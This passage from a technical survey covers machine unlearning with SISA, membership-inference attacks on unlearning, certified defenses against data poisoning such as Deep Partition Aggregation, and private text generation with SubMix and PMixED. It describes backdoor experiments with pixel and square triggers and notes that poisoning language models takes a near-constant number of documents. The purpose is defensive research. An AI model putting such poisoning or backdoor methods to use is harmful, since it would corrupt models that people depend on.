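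Accuracy depends mainly on how many examples of each class a shard model sees. With 20 shards, each model sees about 6,000 examples per class on Purchase, about 3,000 on SVHN and about 64 on ImageNet. On the simple datasets, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. On ImageNet, an undivided model reached a top-5 accuracy of 92.87%, the share of cases in which the correct label was among its five most probable. On average across the shard counts tested, SISA's top-5 accuracy was 16.14 points lower when the models voted and 11.77 points lower when their probabilities were averaged.

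Transfer learning, in which every shard model starts from the same pretrained base model, narrows the gap much further. The paper's introduction puts the remaining loss on complex tasks at about 2 points. The experiment behind this figure used a base model trained on ImageNet and sharded CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small images in 100 classes. With 10 shards, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. Each model again had only about 60 images per class, so the pretraining evidently helped a great deal, though placing the right label in the top five is easier with 100 classes than with 1,000. The guarantee does not cover the data used to pretrain any shared base model, in this case the ImageNet pictures.

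A simpler alternative is to train one model on a single shard and discard the rest of the data. Most deletion requests then need no retraining, and the expected amount of retraining for a single request is 1/S of SISA's. Bourtoule and colleagues found this model consistently less accurate than SISA, which is the reason to keep the other shards.

Later researchers tried to recover accuracy by relaxing the isolation between shards. *SAFE* (2023) lets a shard's model learn from some of the other shards through small add-on modules that take little compute to train. A deletion then affects more than one model, so the expected compute per deletion rises modestly, but accuracy improves enough that shards can be a tenth of the size used by earlier methods. This sharing is acceptable for deletion, but it would weaken a vote meant to resist poisoned data.

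*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to remove whole classes of images by placing each class in a single shard. The slices also contain different classes, and models became less accurate on the earlier classes as they trained on later ones. Replaying 30% of the earlier data at each stage brought accuracy to 73.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

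### Requests that depend on the model's outputs

The proof of exactness assumes that deletion requests are independent of how records were randomly assigned to shards. Gupta and colleagues pointed out that this is unrealistic, since people may request deletion because of what a model reveals about them. For example, if a security researcher publishes an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people are more likely to request deletion, and the attack's success may depend on the random split.

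Their counterexample uses three shards and a dataset that contains every record exactly twice. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for a record in its shard and a blank for anything else. If the two copies of a record fall into different shards, two models return the right label and outvote the third. If both copies fall into the same shard, the other two models return blanks and outvote the correct one. The copies land in different shards two thirds of the time, so the system labels about two thirds of its training records correctly.

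Now suppose someone requests the deletion of every record that the system labels correctly. Only records whose copies share a shard remain, and the system mislabels all of them. If it were retrained from scratch, the remaining records would be split afresh, and the system would again label about two thirds of them correctly. Deletion and full retraining therefore produce very different distributions of models, even though the person making the requests saw only the system's final labels. No remaining model has trained on a deleted record, but the old split is still in place, and after these deletions it no longer looks random.

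The effect also appeared with real networks. Gupta and colleagues trained systems of two and six shards on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and made the shard models public. Networks tend to be overconfident about their training examples, so the experimenters guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the right label. They then deleted the records they had guessed were in the first half of the shards and checked whether the models for those shards became less accurate than the others. If deletion were exact, this would happen in half of all runs, but it happened significantly more often. Adding modest noise to the gradients during training removed the detectable difference and slightly reduced accuracy.

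The general repair also uses differential privacy, but to protect the system's random choices instead of the records. If the published answers reveal little about how the records were split, deletion requests based on those answers can depend on the split only slightly, and the original proof nearly holds. To prove this for SISA, Gupta and colleagues had to draw each shard independently, putting each record in each of the k shards with probability 1/k, so the shards are no longer disjoint. With 20 shards, about 36% of records fall into none and are never used, and about 26% fall into two or more.

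The system answers queries by a noisy vote and retrains completely once it has used up its privacy budget. Gupta and colleagues' formula allows 22 answers between full retrainings when the budget is the largest their theorem allows (ε = 0.5), the privacy loss per answer is 0.01, and δ is one in a million. They acknowledge that their bounds are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

They also observe that deterministic methods do not have this problem. SISA could be made deterministic by fixing its random seeds and computing each record's shard and slice from the record's content, much as Levine and Feizi assign records to shards. Deletion requests would then have no hidden random choices to depend on.

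*Forget Unlearning* (2022) shows that a system can meet the definition Gupta and colleagues use and still expose a deleted record. Someone who knows how the deletion requests are chosen, but has not seen them, can identify the record from the model released after its deletion. The definition compares the updated model with one retrained on the remaining data. But if a record influenced the model's answers, and those answers influenced which other records people deleted, the remaining data contains a trace of the first record that retraining from scratch cannot remove. As a remedy, the paper proposes differential privacy for the records themselves, which Bourtoule and colleagues had set aside as insufficient for deletion.

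### Comparing the model before and after

Deleting a record can also reveal that it was in the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, studied an attacker who queries a model before and after a deletion to learn whether a particular record was the one deleted. This is a form of membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive information. For example, a patient's presence in the training set of a model for one disease suggests that the patient has the disease.

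The attacker first trains substitute models on separate data, deletes known records from them by retraining, and notes how the predicted probabilities change for the deleted records and, for comparison, for records that were never in the training data. The attacker then trains a classifier on these examples and applies it to the real pair of models, from before and after a deletion. Attacks are scored by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. For one decision tree, the usual attack on a single model scored near 0.5, little better than guessing, while the before-and-after attack scored 0.89.

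The increase was greatest for models that generalize well. Such a model responds to training records and new records in almost the same way, so the model alone reveals little about which records it was trained on, and most of the evidence comes from how its outputs change after the deletion. The attack still worked when the owner deleted several records together or added new ones at the same time.

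Exact unlearning gives no protection against an attacker who compares the new model with the old one. The definition requires only that the new model look like one never trained on the record. Even after retraining from scratch, the attacker still has the old model's answers.

SISA nevertheless weakened the attack when Chen and colleagues tested it with five shards and averaged probabilities, because averaging dilutes one record's influence on the final output. If a deletion lowers the affected model's probability for a label from 0.95 to 0.70, the average of the five falls by only 0.05. The protection depends on keeping the individual outputs secret, because an attacker who can query the shard models separately sees the full drop and can identify the one model that changed.

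Defenses that worked included releasing only the predicted label, differential privacy, and temperature scaling, which makes the published probabilities less extreme. Publishing only the highest probability did not stop the attack. A SISA system that takes a majority vote and returns only the winner therefore combines dilution with an effective defense, but gives up the accuracy that averaging can recover.

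### Rare classes and uneven requests

The shortage of examples per class is worst for classes that were already rare. If a class has 100 examples, each of 20 shard models gets five on average, and some will get one or none. Voting can make the problem worse, because the majority can outvote the few models that have learned to recognize the class. *CLUE* (2026) credits Koch and Soll with drawing attention to SISA's difficulty with unbalanced classes. Lecture slides from Babeș-Bolyai University, *Intelligent techniques Lecture12*, describe the same weakness in medical imaging, where performance on underrepresented classes drops significantly regardless of how the data is sliced.

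Deletion requests may come mainly from one group. De Min, Roy and colleagues found in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (2025) that a model can perform worse for a group when most of the deleted data comes from that group. They studied unlearning in general, but under SISA the group's remaining examples are also spread thinly over the shards.

The evidence on fairness between groups is more favorable to SISA. Zhang and colleagues compared SISA with full retraining and AmnesiacML on three standard datasets covering income, bank customers and reoffending. They used four measures of the gap between groups, such as the difference in how often men and women received the favorable prediction. The choice of method made little difference before any deletion or after deletions spread evenly over the data. When deletions were uneven, SISA produced fairer results than either alternative. The models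 were small networks with one hidden layer and predicted only two outcomes, so the test provides little evidence about rare classes in tasks with many classes. A system can also narrow the gap between two groups while becoming less accurate for both.

An owner who can predict which records are likely to be deleted can group them to reduce retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with customers in three countries, where people in one country, with 10% of the data, were ten times as likely to request deletion as those in the largest. Sorting records by their probability of deletion put the most likely deletions into a few small shards and reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy on SVHN fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people badly served by a model may be the most likely to want their data erased, so grouping their records could make its predictions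 less fair. The system would also learn about these people only through a few models trained on little data, which the other models can outvote.

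## Certified defenses against poisoned data, 2020 to 2023

An owner whose data has been poisoned usually doesn't know which records to remove, as they would with a deletion request, so a defense has to keep the system's answers correct while the poisoned records are still in the training set. Most early defenses tried to detect suspicious records or reduce their effect during training, and attackers who adapted to a defense often broke it. From 2020, researchers used votes among separately trained models to prove limits on what an attacker could do. A certificate gives the number of training records, called the certified radius, that an attacker can change without changing the system's answer to a particular input. It holds for every attack of that size, including new ones.

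Differentially private training also gives a certificate, because it limits the effect of any one record, but the limit loosens quickly as the number of changed records grows. At ε = 0.3, changing 50 records can alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^15, or about three million. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) tested private training on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Against 50 poisoned images, it guaranteed no accuracy, while their method, a vote among many models, guaranteed 97%.

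### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

Levine and Feizi call their method Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It has three steps.

1. A hash function, which turns any record into a number, assigns each record to one of k shards. For images, the number is the sum of the pixel values, and its remainder after division by k gives the shard.
2. The builder trains one model on each shard, with every source of randomness fixed.
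3. Each model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins, even if it has no majority. In a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

The hash depends only on the record itself, so inserting one record cannot move the others to different shards. A hash that sums pixel values looks easy to manipulate. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) replaced it with a randomly weighted sum, which makes it harder to steer a poisoned image into a chosen shard. The certificate does not depend on this change, because it already assumes that every poisoned record lands in the shard where it does the most damage.

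Training has to be deterministic because the proof holds only if identical shards produce identical models. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each shard's records before training, so that their original order makes no difference, and give each model a different fixed random seed. When all the models shared a seed, they tended to make the same mistakes, and the vote was usually slightly less accurate.

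### The certificate and its proof

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c, and n_c′ the number for another label c′. The certified radius is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all other labels, and t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 if it would lose. Apart from the adjustment for ties, this is half the vote margin, rounded down.

To prove it, suppose an attacker inserts or removes r records in total. These changes affect at most r shards, and so at most r models. At worst, r models switch from c to the same rival. Then c loses r votes and the rival gains r, so c's lead shrinks by 2r. If r is at most ρ, c still leads or wins a tie.

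Suppose 50 shard models cast 30, 12 and 8 votes for three labels, and ties go to the label with the lower number. The winner leads the runner-up by 18 votes. Nine changed votes could tie them at 21, so the radius is 9 if the winner has the lower number and 8 if the runner-up does. The third label is too far behind to affect the radius.

An altered record counts as one removal and one insertion, so a radius of 9 covers nine inserted records but only four altered ones. With 50 shards, the radius cannot exceed 25, because switching 25 votes turns even a unanimous vote into a tie.

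The theorem also applies when the training data is already poisoned. If the trained system's votes give a radius of nine, every training set within nine insertions or removals of the poisoned one produces the same answer. That includes the clean set, provided the attacker made no more than nine such changes.

### More shards, larger radius, lower accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median radius in the table is the largest number of training images an attacker can insert or remove while DPA still guarantees the correct label for half of the test images.

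| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
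| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More shards raise the ceiling on the radius, but each model then learns from fewer examples and the models agree less. On MNIST, the higher ceiling outweighs the loss of agreement. With 3,000 shards, each model sees about two examples of each digit and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right for 93% of images because the models make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the loss of agreement matters more. Going from 50 shards to 250 raises the ceiling from 25 to 125, but the median radius falls from 9 to 5. With 1,000 shards there is no median radius, because the vote is wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack.

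The protection is therefore substantial only for tasks that can nearly be learned from a handful of examples. A median radius of 509 on MNIST is 0.85% of the training set, while a radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 is less than 0.02% and comes with 70% accuracy.

### When only the labels can be wrong

Accuracy drops much less if the attacker can change labels but not images, as when a company collects its own photographs and pays strangers to label them. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, semi-supervised DPA, lets every shard model learn from all the images and keeps only the labels separate. On CIFAR-10, a single network first learns visual features from all the images, without their labels. Each shard model is then a linear classifier trained on those features and its own shard's labels.

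The assignment to shards ignores the labels, so changing a label affects one shard rather than up to two. The builder can also sort the images and assign them to shards in rotation, which keeps the shards equal in size. This is safe here because the attacker cannot insert images.

On CIFAR-10, this system was 90.89% accurate with 50 shards and 89.02% accurate with 1,000. With 1,000 shards, its median radius was 392 changed labels, while the best earlier certificate covered 175. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, the median radius was 645.

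In an extreme case, again with the task of telling 1s from 7s, each of the 13,007 training images formed its own shard. Nearly all of the learning took place without labels, as an algorithm sorted the images into two clusters. The labels were needed only to determine which cluster was which digit. The system was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer would have stayed correct even if 5,952 labels, or 45.8% of the total, had been changed.

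These certificates hold only if the images are trustworthy. Every shard model uses the same features, so one inserted or altered image could affect all of them and void the guarantee. A base model pretrained on outside data must be trusted in the same way. Jia and colleagues greatly improved their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using features from a network trained on ImageNet, and noted that this assumes nobody had poisoned that network.

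### Random samples instead of disjoint shards

Jia and colleagues derived their certificate for bagging, with samples of s records each, drawn with replacement from a training set of n. Most of these samples miss a small number of poisoned records altogether. If the attacker alters r records, a sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. Leaving aside tiny rounding terms, the winning label is safe as long as

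2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)^s) < p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a model trained on a random sample gives the winning label and the runner-up. This is DPA's rule in terms of proportions: the share of affected models must be less than half the lead. With samples of 100 MNIST images and 100 altered images among 60,000, about 15% of samples contain an altered image, so the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points. At these settings, Jia and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 91.1% of test images.

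Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly because there are too many possible samples. Jia and colleagues estimated them from the votes of 1,000 trained models, so a certificate can be wrong by chance. They limited the probability of any false certificate among 10,000 test images to at most 0.1%. A deployed system that keeps certifying new inputs would eventually certify more than that limit covers. DPA doesn't have this problem because its certificates are exact.

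They also proved that their radius is tight, meaning that no larger one is possible for an arbitrary learning algorithm if only p₁ and p₂ are known. A certificate that uses more information about how the models voted can still give a larger radius.

Disjoint shards are nearly as robust as ideal random sampling. Levine and Feizi calculated that changing 200 labels in a training set the size of MNIST, with 50 labels per model, would affect 15.4% of models trained on random subsets and at most 16.7% of those trained on disjoint ones. With only a few models, random sampling does much worse. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained 20 models, each on 5% of the Bank dataset. When they assigned shards by a hash, they could guarantee that at least 9,009 of 10,000 predictions would stay the same if an attacker made two changes. With random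 samples they could guarantee none, because two records could together appear in the training data of half the models.

### Larger certificates from the same data

DPA's guarantee is based on the worst case, in which every poisoned record turns a vote for the winner into a vote for its closest rival. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which makes this worst case less severe by letting the training sets overlap. It splits the data into k·d small parts and copies each part into d of k·d training sets, so each model still learns from 1/k of the data and each record still reaches 1/k of the models. With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models, and each record reaches 16 of them.

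Those 16 models seldom all vote for the winner. If ten vote for the winner, four for the rival and two for some other label, corrupting all 16 shrinks the lead by at most 2·10 + 2 = 22 votes, because the rival already has four of the votes. A DPA-style calculation would put the maximum at 32. The certificate computes this loss for every part of the data and adds up the r largest. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same, and the share of test images with a guaranteed correct label rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. Those gains required training 32 times as many models.

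*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting that needs no extra training. In an ordinary vote, a model that votes for a third label does not affect the choice between the top two. But a neural network scores every label, so in the second round each model can vote for whichever of the top two it scores higher.

Take the earlier vote of 30, 12 and 8, with the winner favored in ties. Suppose the eight models that chose the third label prefer the winner to the runner-up by 6 to 2. The second round then ends 36 to 14, and reversing it takes 12 changes, compared with 10 in the plain vote. But two rounds also give the attacker more ways to succeed:

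- The attacker can push the winner into third place in the first round, which takes 14 changes in this example.
- The attacker can also replace the runner-up with the third label, which takes only 3 changes, but that label must then beat the winner in the second round. If the 12 models that chose the runner-up split evenly between the other two labels, this also takes 12 changes in all.

The certificate uses the attack that needs the fewest changes to the training data, so the radius rises from 9 to 11. The radius can also fall: if all eight models preferred the runner-up, the second round would be 30 to 20 and the radius only 5. In the experiments, the method slightly reduced accuracy without an attack but helped against larger attacks. It raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB. Training the models for CIFAR-10 with 250 shards took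 about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation at d = 16.

Rezaei and colleagues also trained several models on each shard with different random seeds and averaged their scores before the vote. The guarantee still holds because all the models in a group see the same shard. With 32 models per shard on CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed the correct label for 47.6% of test images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same amount of training. The 47.6% figure is hard to interpret because the method reached only 27.5% with 16 models per shard, and in the other comparisons reported, doubling the number of models per shard added less than half a percentage point.

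### One poisoned training set, many inputs

The certificates described so far treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could poison the training set anew for each one, but the same training set is used for all of them. Wang and colleagues give the example of two test images and an attacker who can make the system mislabel either one but not both. Separate certificates can't guarantee either answer, even though at least one will be correct.

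Chen and colleagues compute a collective certificate for the whole test set. For DPA, the attacker chooses only which shards to corrupt. They give each shard a variable that is 1 if the attacker corrupts it and 0 if not, then find the largest number of predictions the attacker can change by corrupting at most r shards. Subtracting that number from the size of the test set gives the number of predictions guaranteed not to change.

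This is an integer program, which can take impractically long to solve exactly. A faster method splits the test set into groups, finds the worst attack on each group, and adds up the losses. The total is still a valid guarantee, but a weaker one, because the attacker can choose different shards for different groups. With one test point per group, the result is the same as that of the separate certificates.

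On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and 10,000 test images, the separate certificates guaranteed 5,864 correct answers against five changes, and the collective certificate guaranteed 6,147. Against ten changes, the numbers were 4,705 and 5,113. Splitting the test set into groups gave better guarantees than solving for the whole set at once, because the solver ran out of time on the larger problem. The gain requires no new models, but it applies only to a known set of inputs taken together and does not show whether a particular answer is safe.

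### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Each of these methods usually adds only a few points to DPA's certified accuracy. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, offer a possible reason. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean records to label a given input reliably, no defense can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. They assume an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove records. If one record in n is poisoned, any n records will contain about one poisoned record on average, so a learner cannot rely on getting the clean sample it needs.

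"About" means within a constant factor that the conjecture does not specify. If a task needs 1,000 records and the training set has 50,000, the limit would be 50 times that constant.

If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is as good as any defense up to a constant factor. If that learner needs n of the N training records to be right most of the time, the builder can make N/n shards of n records each. The winning label then leads by a fixed share of the N/n votes, so the radius, the number of poisoned records the defense is certified to tolerate, is also a fixed share of N/n.

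The paper proves its claim for three artificial tasks. In the first, the inputs form k distinct clusters, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. This takes on the order of k records, and an attacker can defeat any learner by changing about 1/k of the training set. The second task is to memorize the labels of m unrelated inputs, and the same relation holds with m in place of k. In the third, the points in each class are normally distributed around an unknown center. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, such as one that always gives the same answer. The claim remains a conjecture for every real task, including those that involve photographs or text.

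A more general argument supports it. Suppose two possible data sources require different answers, and let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Telling the sources apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ records. An attacker who changes a fraction δ of the training set on average can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other.

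The words "at least" leave a gap, which can be large when labels are noisy. Suppose that 51% of the records for some input carry label A and 49% carry label B. A learner needs about 4,100 records to identify the more common label with 90% reliability, so for one million such records N/n is about 240. But A leads by about 20,000 records, so counting the labels withstands nearly 20,000 insertions, while DPA with 240 shards would have a radius of about 100. The discrepancy grows without limit as the labels get noisier, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture, and with it the case for DPA as a near-optimal defense, is therefore more plausible for tasks with clean labels, such as recognizing digits, than for tasks with ambiguous data.

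The paper's practical advice is to use learners that need less data, because they allow more shards at the same accuracy. This advice does not depend on the conjecture. Wang and colleagues tested it with stronger data augmentation, which adds distorted copies of the training images. Their models matched the old accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB. They then split the data into more shards, and at similar certified accuracy, the number of changes DPA could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

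### DPA on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a much harder task, ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. To save computation, they made the shard models narrower. The computation in most layers of a network grows with the square of their width, so if the width is divided by √k, k models together need about as much computation as one full-sized model. The last column gives the time needed to classify 50,000 images in batches of 128.

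| Shards | Highest possible radius | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undivided) | 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 3.3 hours | 32 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 3.0 hours | 47 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds |
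| 16 | 8 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Splitting the training data into sixteen shards lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, and even a unanimous vote among the sixteen models withstands only eight changes to the 1.28 million records. Using narrower models explains little of the loss, because when Wang and Feizi halved the width of the model trained on all the data, its accuracy fell by less than two points.

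Accuracy fell less on easier versions of the task. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's top 100 guesses out of 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 shards. Training became faster, but prediction took up to eight times as long, partly because the final layer, which scores every class, shrinks more slowly than the others.

Voting did little to make up for weak shard models, so a builder can estimate in advance how many shards a task allows by dividing the size of the dataset, N, by n, the number of records one model needs to reach the target accuracy. This is the same N/n as in the conjecture. A builder can find n by training a few trial models on small fractions of the data, which takes much less compute than training several complete systems.

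### Protection beyond the certified radius

A certificate assumes that one poisoned record is enough to control a model completely. Real attacks usually need more, so voting can help even when the number of poisoned records is far above the certified radius. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by putting a black square at the center of some training images and relabeling them as one target class. They measured how often the square made the system predict that class.

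| Trigger | Poisoned images | Success against the undivided model | Success against 16 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

A random division leaves each shard with about the same percentage of poisoned images as the whole dataset. The division still helped because the number of poisoned images mattered too. When 1,281 poisoned images are divided among the shards, each gets only about 80, too few for a model to learn a one-pixel trigger reliably. Wang and Feizi call this effect poisoning overfitting, because a model that sees only a few poisoned examples fits them without learning a trigger that works on new images. Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of documents to poison language models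 of different sizes, which also suggests that the count matters more than the percentage. This protection is an observed tendency without a proof, and it had almost disappeared for the large square by 1,281 images.

### Wrong answers and triggers that need no poisoning

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If 45 of 50 shard models mistake a cat for a dog and the other five vote "cat", the wrong answer has a radius of about 20. Published figures for certified accuracy exclude such cases because the researchers know the true labels of their test images. A user with a new photograph sees only the predicted label and its radius. These certificates also apply to a single choice from a fixed list of labels, so extending them to generated text, which involves a long sequence of choices, needs further work.

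Against a backdoor, the certificate must cover the photograph with the trigger already on it. The trigger can change how the models vote, so this photograph may have a much smaller certified radius than the original. If the attack stays within that radius, the system labels the photograph as it would have without the poisoned records. Wang and Feizi point out that this defeats the attacker only if the trigger has no effect on a cleanly trained system. A patch that covers the object, or a pattern designed to mislead image classifiers in general, can change the label without any poisoning and may mislead most of the shard models at once.

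## Private text generation from separately trained models, 2022 to 2026

Noisy voting becomes much harder when the output is text, because the models choose among tens of thousands of tokens instead of a few labels. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the experiments in this section, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the owner adds noise of standard deviation 40 to every token's vote count, the largest noise value is typically about 170. A token with no votes could then beat one chosen by 150 of 250 teachers.

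Teachers' votes also split more in text generation than in digit labeling, where each picture has one right label. "The dog barked at the" has dozens of good continuations, and teachers that sample independently scatter their votes among them. Each token also uses some of the privacy budget, so the budget PATE used to label 286 digits at ε = 1.97 would run out after a couple of paragraphs of text. Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) adapted PATE's noisy vote to GPT-2 in *SUBMIX*, but at a strict privacy setting the result was no better than the public model alone, even for one token.

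### Protecting the answers instead of the weights

Most of the methods that followed aim at private prediction, which Dwork and Feldman formalized in 2018. The owner trains the models in the ordinary way and keeps their weights secret. Users send queries and receive tokens, and the whole record of queries and answers must be differentially private, even if each query depends on earlier answers. By contrast, DP-SGD adds noise during training to make the weights themselves differentially private, so the owner can publish them and answer any number of queries.

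Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) argue in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* that DP-SGD guards against an attacker who can see the model's weights, which is rarely possible because most commercial models are reachable only through an interface that returns text. Private prediction gives up some protection in exchange for accuracy. As with PATE's teachers, the guarantee doesn't cover the weights, and every answer uses up part of the privacy budget.

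The experiments mostly use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### Mixing private models with a public one

SubMix, the method of Ginart and colleagues, replaces noise with a public model. It works as follows.

1. The owner splits the users at random into k parts, splits each part into two halves, and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each half.
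2. For each token, the system looks at each pair of models and mixes both of their distributions with the public one. It finds the largest private share, λ, at which the two mixtures stay within a set Rényi divergence of each other.
3. It averages λ over the pairs and uses this average to mix the mean of all the private distributions with the public distribution.
4. It calculates how much the result would change without each part's data and subtracts that amount from the part's privacy budget.
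5. If every part has budget left, the system samples a token from the mixture. Otherwise it stops using the private models for good and samples from the public one.

The two halves of a part contain different users, so if their models agree, the prediction probably doesn't depend on any one person. If one model has memorized something, the two disagree, which lowers λ and shifts the output toward the public model.

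Ginart and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, mostly dividing the data into eight parts, which required 16 models. Over 1,024 tokens, SubMix lowered perplexity from the public model's 37.5 to 26.9, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 20.0. SubMix therefore achieved about 61% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, although the paper's introduction reports nearly 75%.

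The privacy guarantee is looser than it appears. The reported ε of 2 is a Rényi divergence of order 2, which the standard formula converts to an ε of about 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The guarantee also compares outputs only with and without one part of the actual dataset, whereas differential privacy covers every possible dataset. Finally, the point where the system stops using the private models depends on the private text, so it reveals a little about that text.

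To test extraction, Ginart and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that each contained a secret number of two to five digits. The ordinary model returned real secrets at least 90% of the time. SubMix prevented this even at ε = 100, where the formal bound guarantees almost no privacy.

### A fixed guarantee for every token

Flemings and colleagues wanted a standard guarantee that the owner could set in advance. Their method is called PMixED.

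1. The owner splits the private text into N disjoint shards and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each, using LoRA.
2. The owner fixes the number of tokens T and the total privacy budget, and derives from them a radius r.
3. For each token, the system selects each shard model with probability q. If it selects none, it uses the public model alone.
4. It mixes each selected model's distribution pᵢ with the public distribution p₀, giving λᵢpᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p₀. It takes the largest λᵢ that keeps the Rényi divergence between the mixture and p₀ at or below r in both directions.
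5. It averages the mixtures and samples one token from the average.

The system adds no noise because sampling already makes the output random. Privacy requires only that the distribution stay nearly the same when one shard model drops out. If the system uses all N models, the stated bound on the privacy loss per token at order α is

(1/(α − 1)) · ln[(N − 1 + e^(4r(α−1))) / N].

The division by N is there because each model supplies only 1/N of the average. The factor of 4 covers the case where a shard model and the rest of the ensemble lie on opposite sides of the public model. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two probabilities, and the bound becomes ln[(N − 1 + e^(2r)) / N].

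In a one-token example of the infinite-order version, five shard models predict the next token after "The dog barked at the". Here r = ln 2, so no mixture may more than double or halve a public probability. The fifth model has memorized a passage about the moon.

| Next token | Public model | Each of four shard models | Fifth shard model | Fifth after mixing | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
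| cat | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.060 | 0.594 | 0.679 |
| stranger | 0.390 | 0.292 | 0.040 | 0.386 | 0.311 |
| moon | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.0104 |

The first four models are already within the limit, so they keep their full weight. The fifth may contribute only about 1% of its own distribution, which lowers its probability for "moon" from 0.900 to 0.020. The average for "moon" is then 1.3 times the 0.008 it would be without the fifth model. The bound allows a factor of up to (4 + 4)/5 = 1.6, or ε = 0.47. A plain average would have given "moon" a probability of 0.186, about 23 times as high as without the fifth model. "Cat" still rises from 0.600 to 0.679, so the private text still influences the output.

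With 80 models and the same radius, the privacy loss is at most 0.037 per token, which adds up to 38 over 1,024 tokens. The owner can fit 1,024 tokens into ε = 8 by simple addition only by shrinking the radius until no model can raise a public probability by more than about 28%. PMixED can use a looser limit because it uses a finite order and consults a random selection of models.

The proof for finite orders has a gap. It compares one shard model with the others through the public model, using an inequality that requires the divergence limit to hold at every order, but the algorithm enforces the limit at only one. Suppose the order is 2, r is 0.5 and there are 80 shard models. The public model gives a rare token a probability of one in a million, one shard model gives it 0.0008, and the other 79 give it 1.6 × 10⁻¹². All 80 satisfy the limit without mixing. But including that one model raises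 the token's average probability by a factor of about six million, and the true divergence is 4.15, while the formula gives 0.077. Distributions this extreme may be very rare, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover them. Limiting the probability ratios, as in the worked example, would close the gap, though the output would depend more on the public model.

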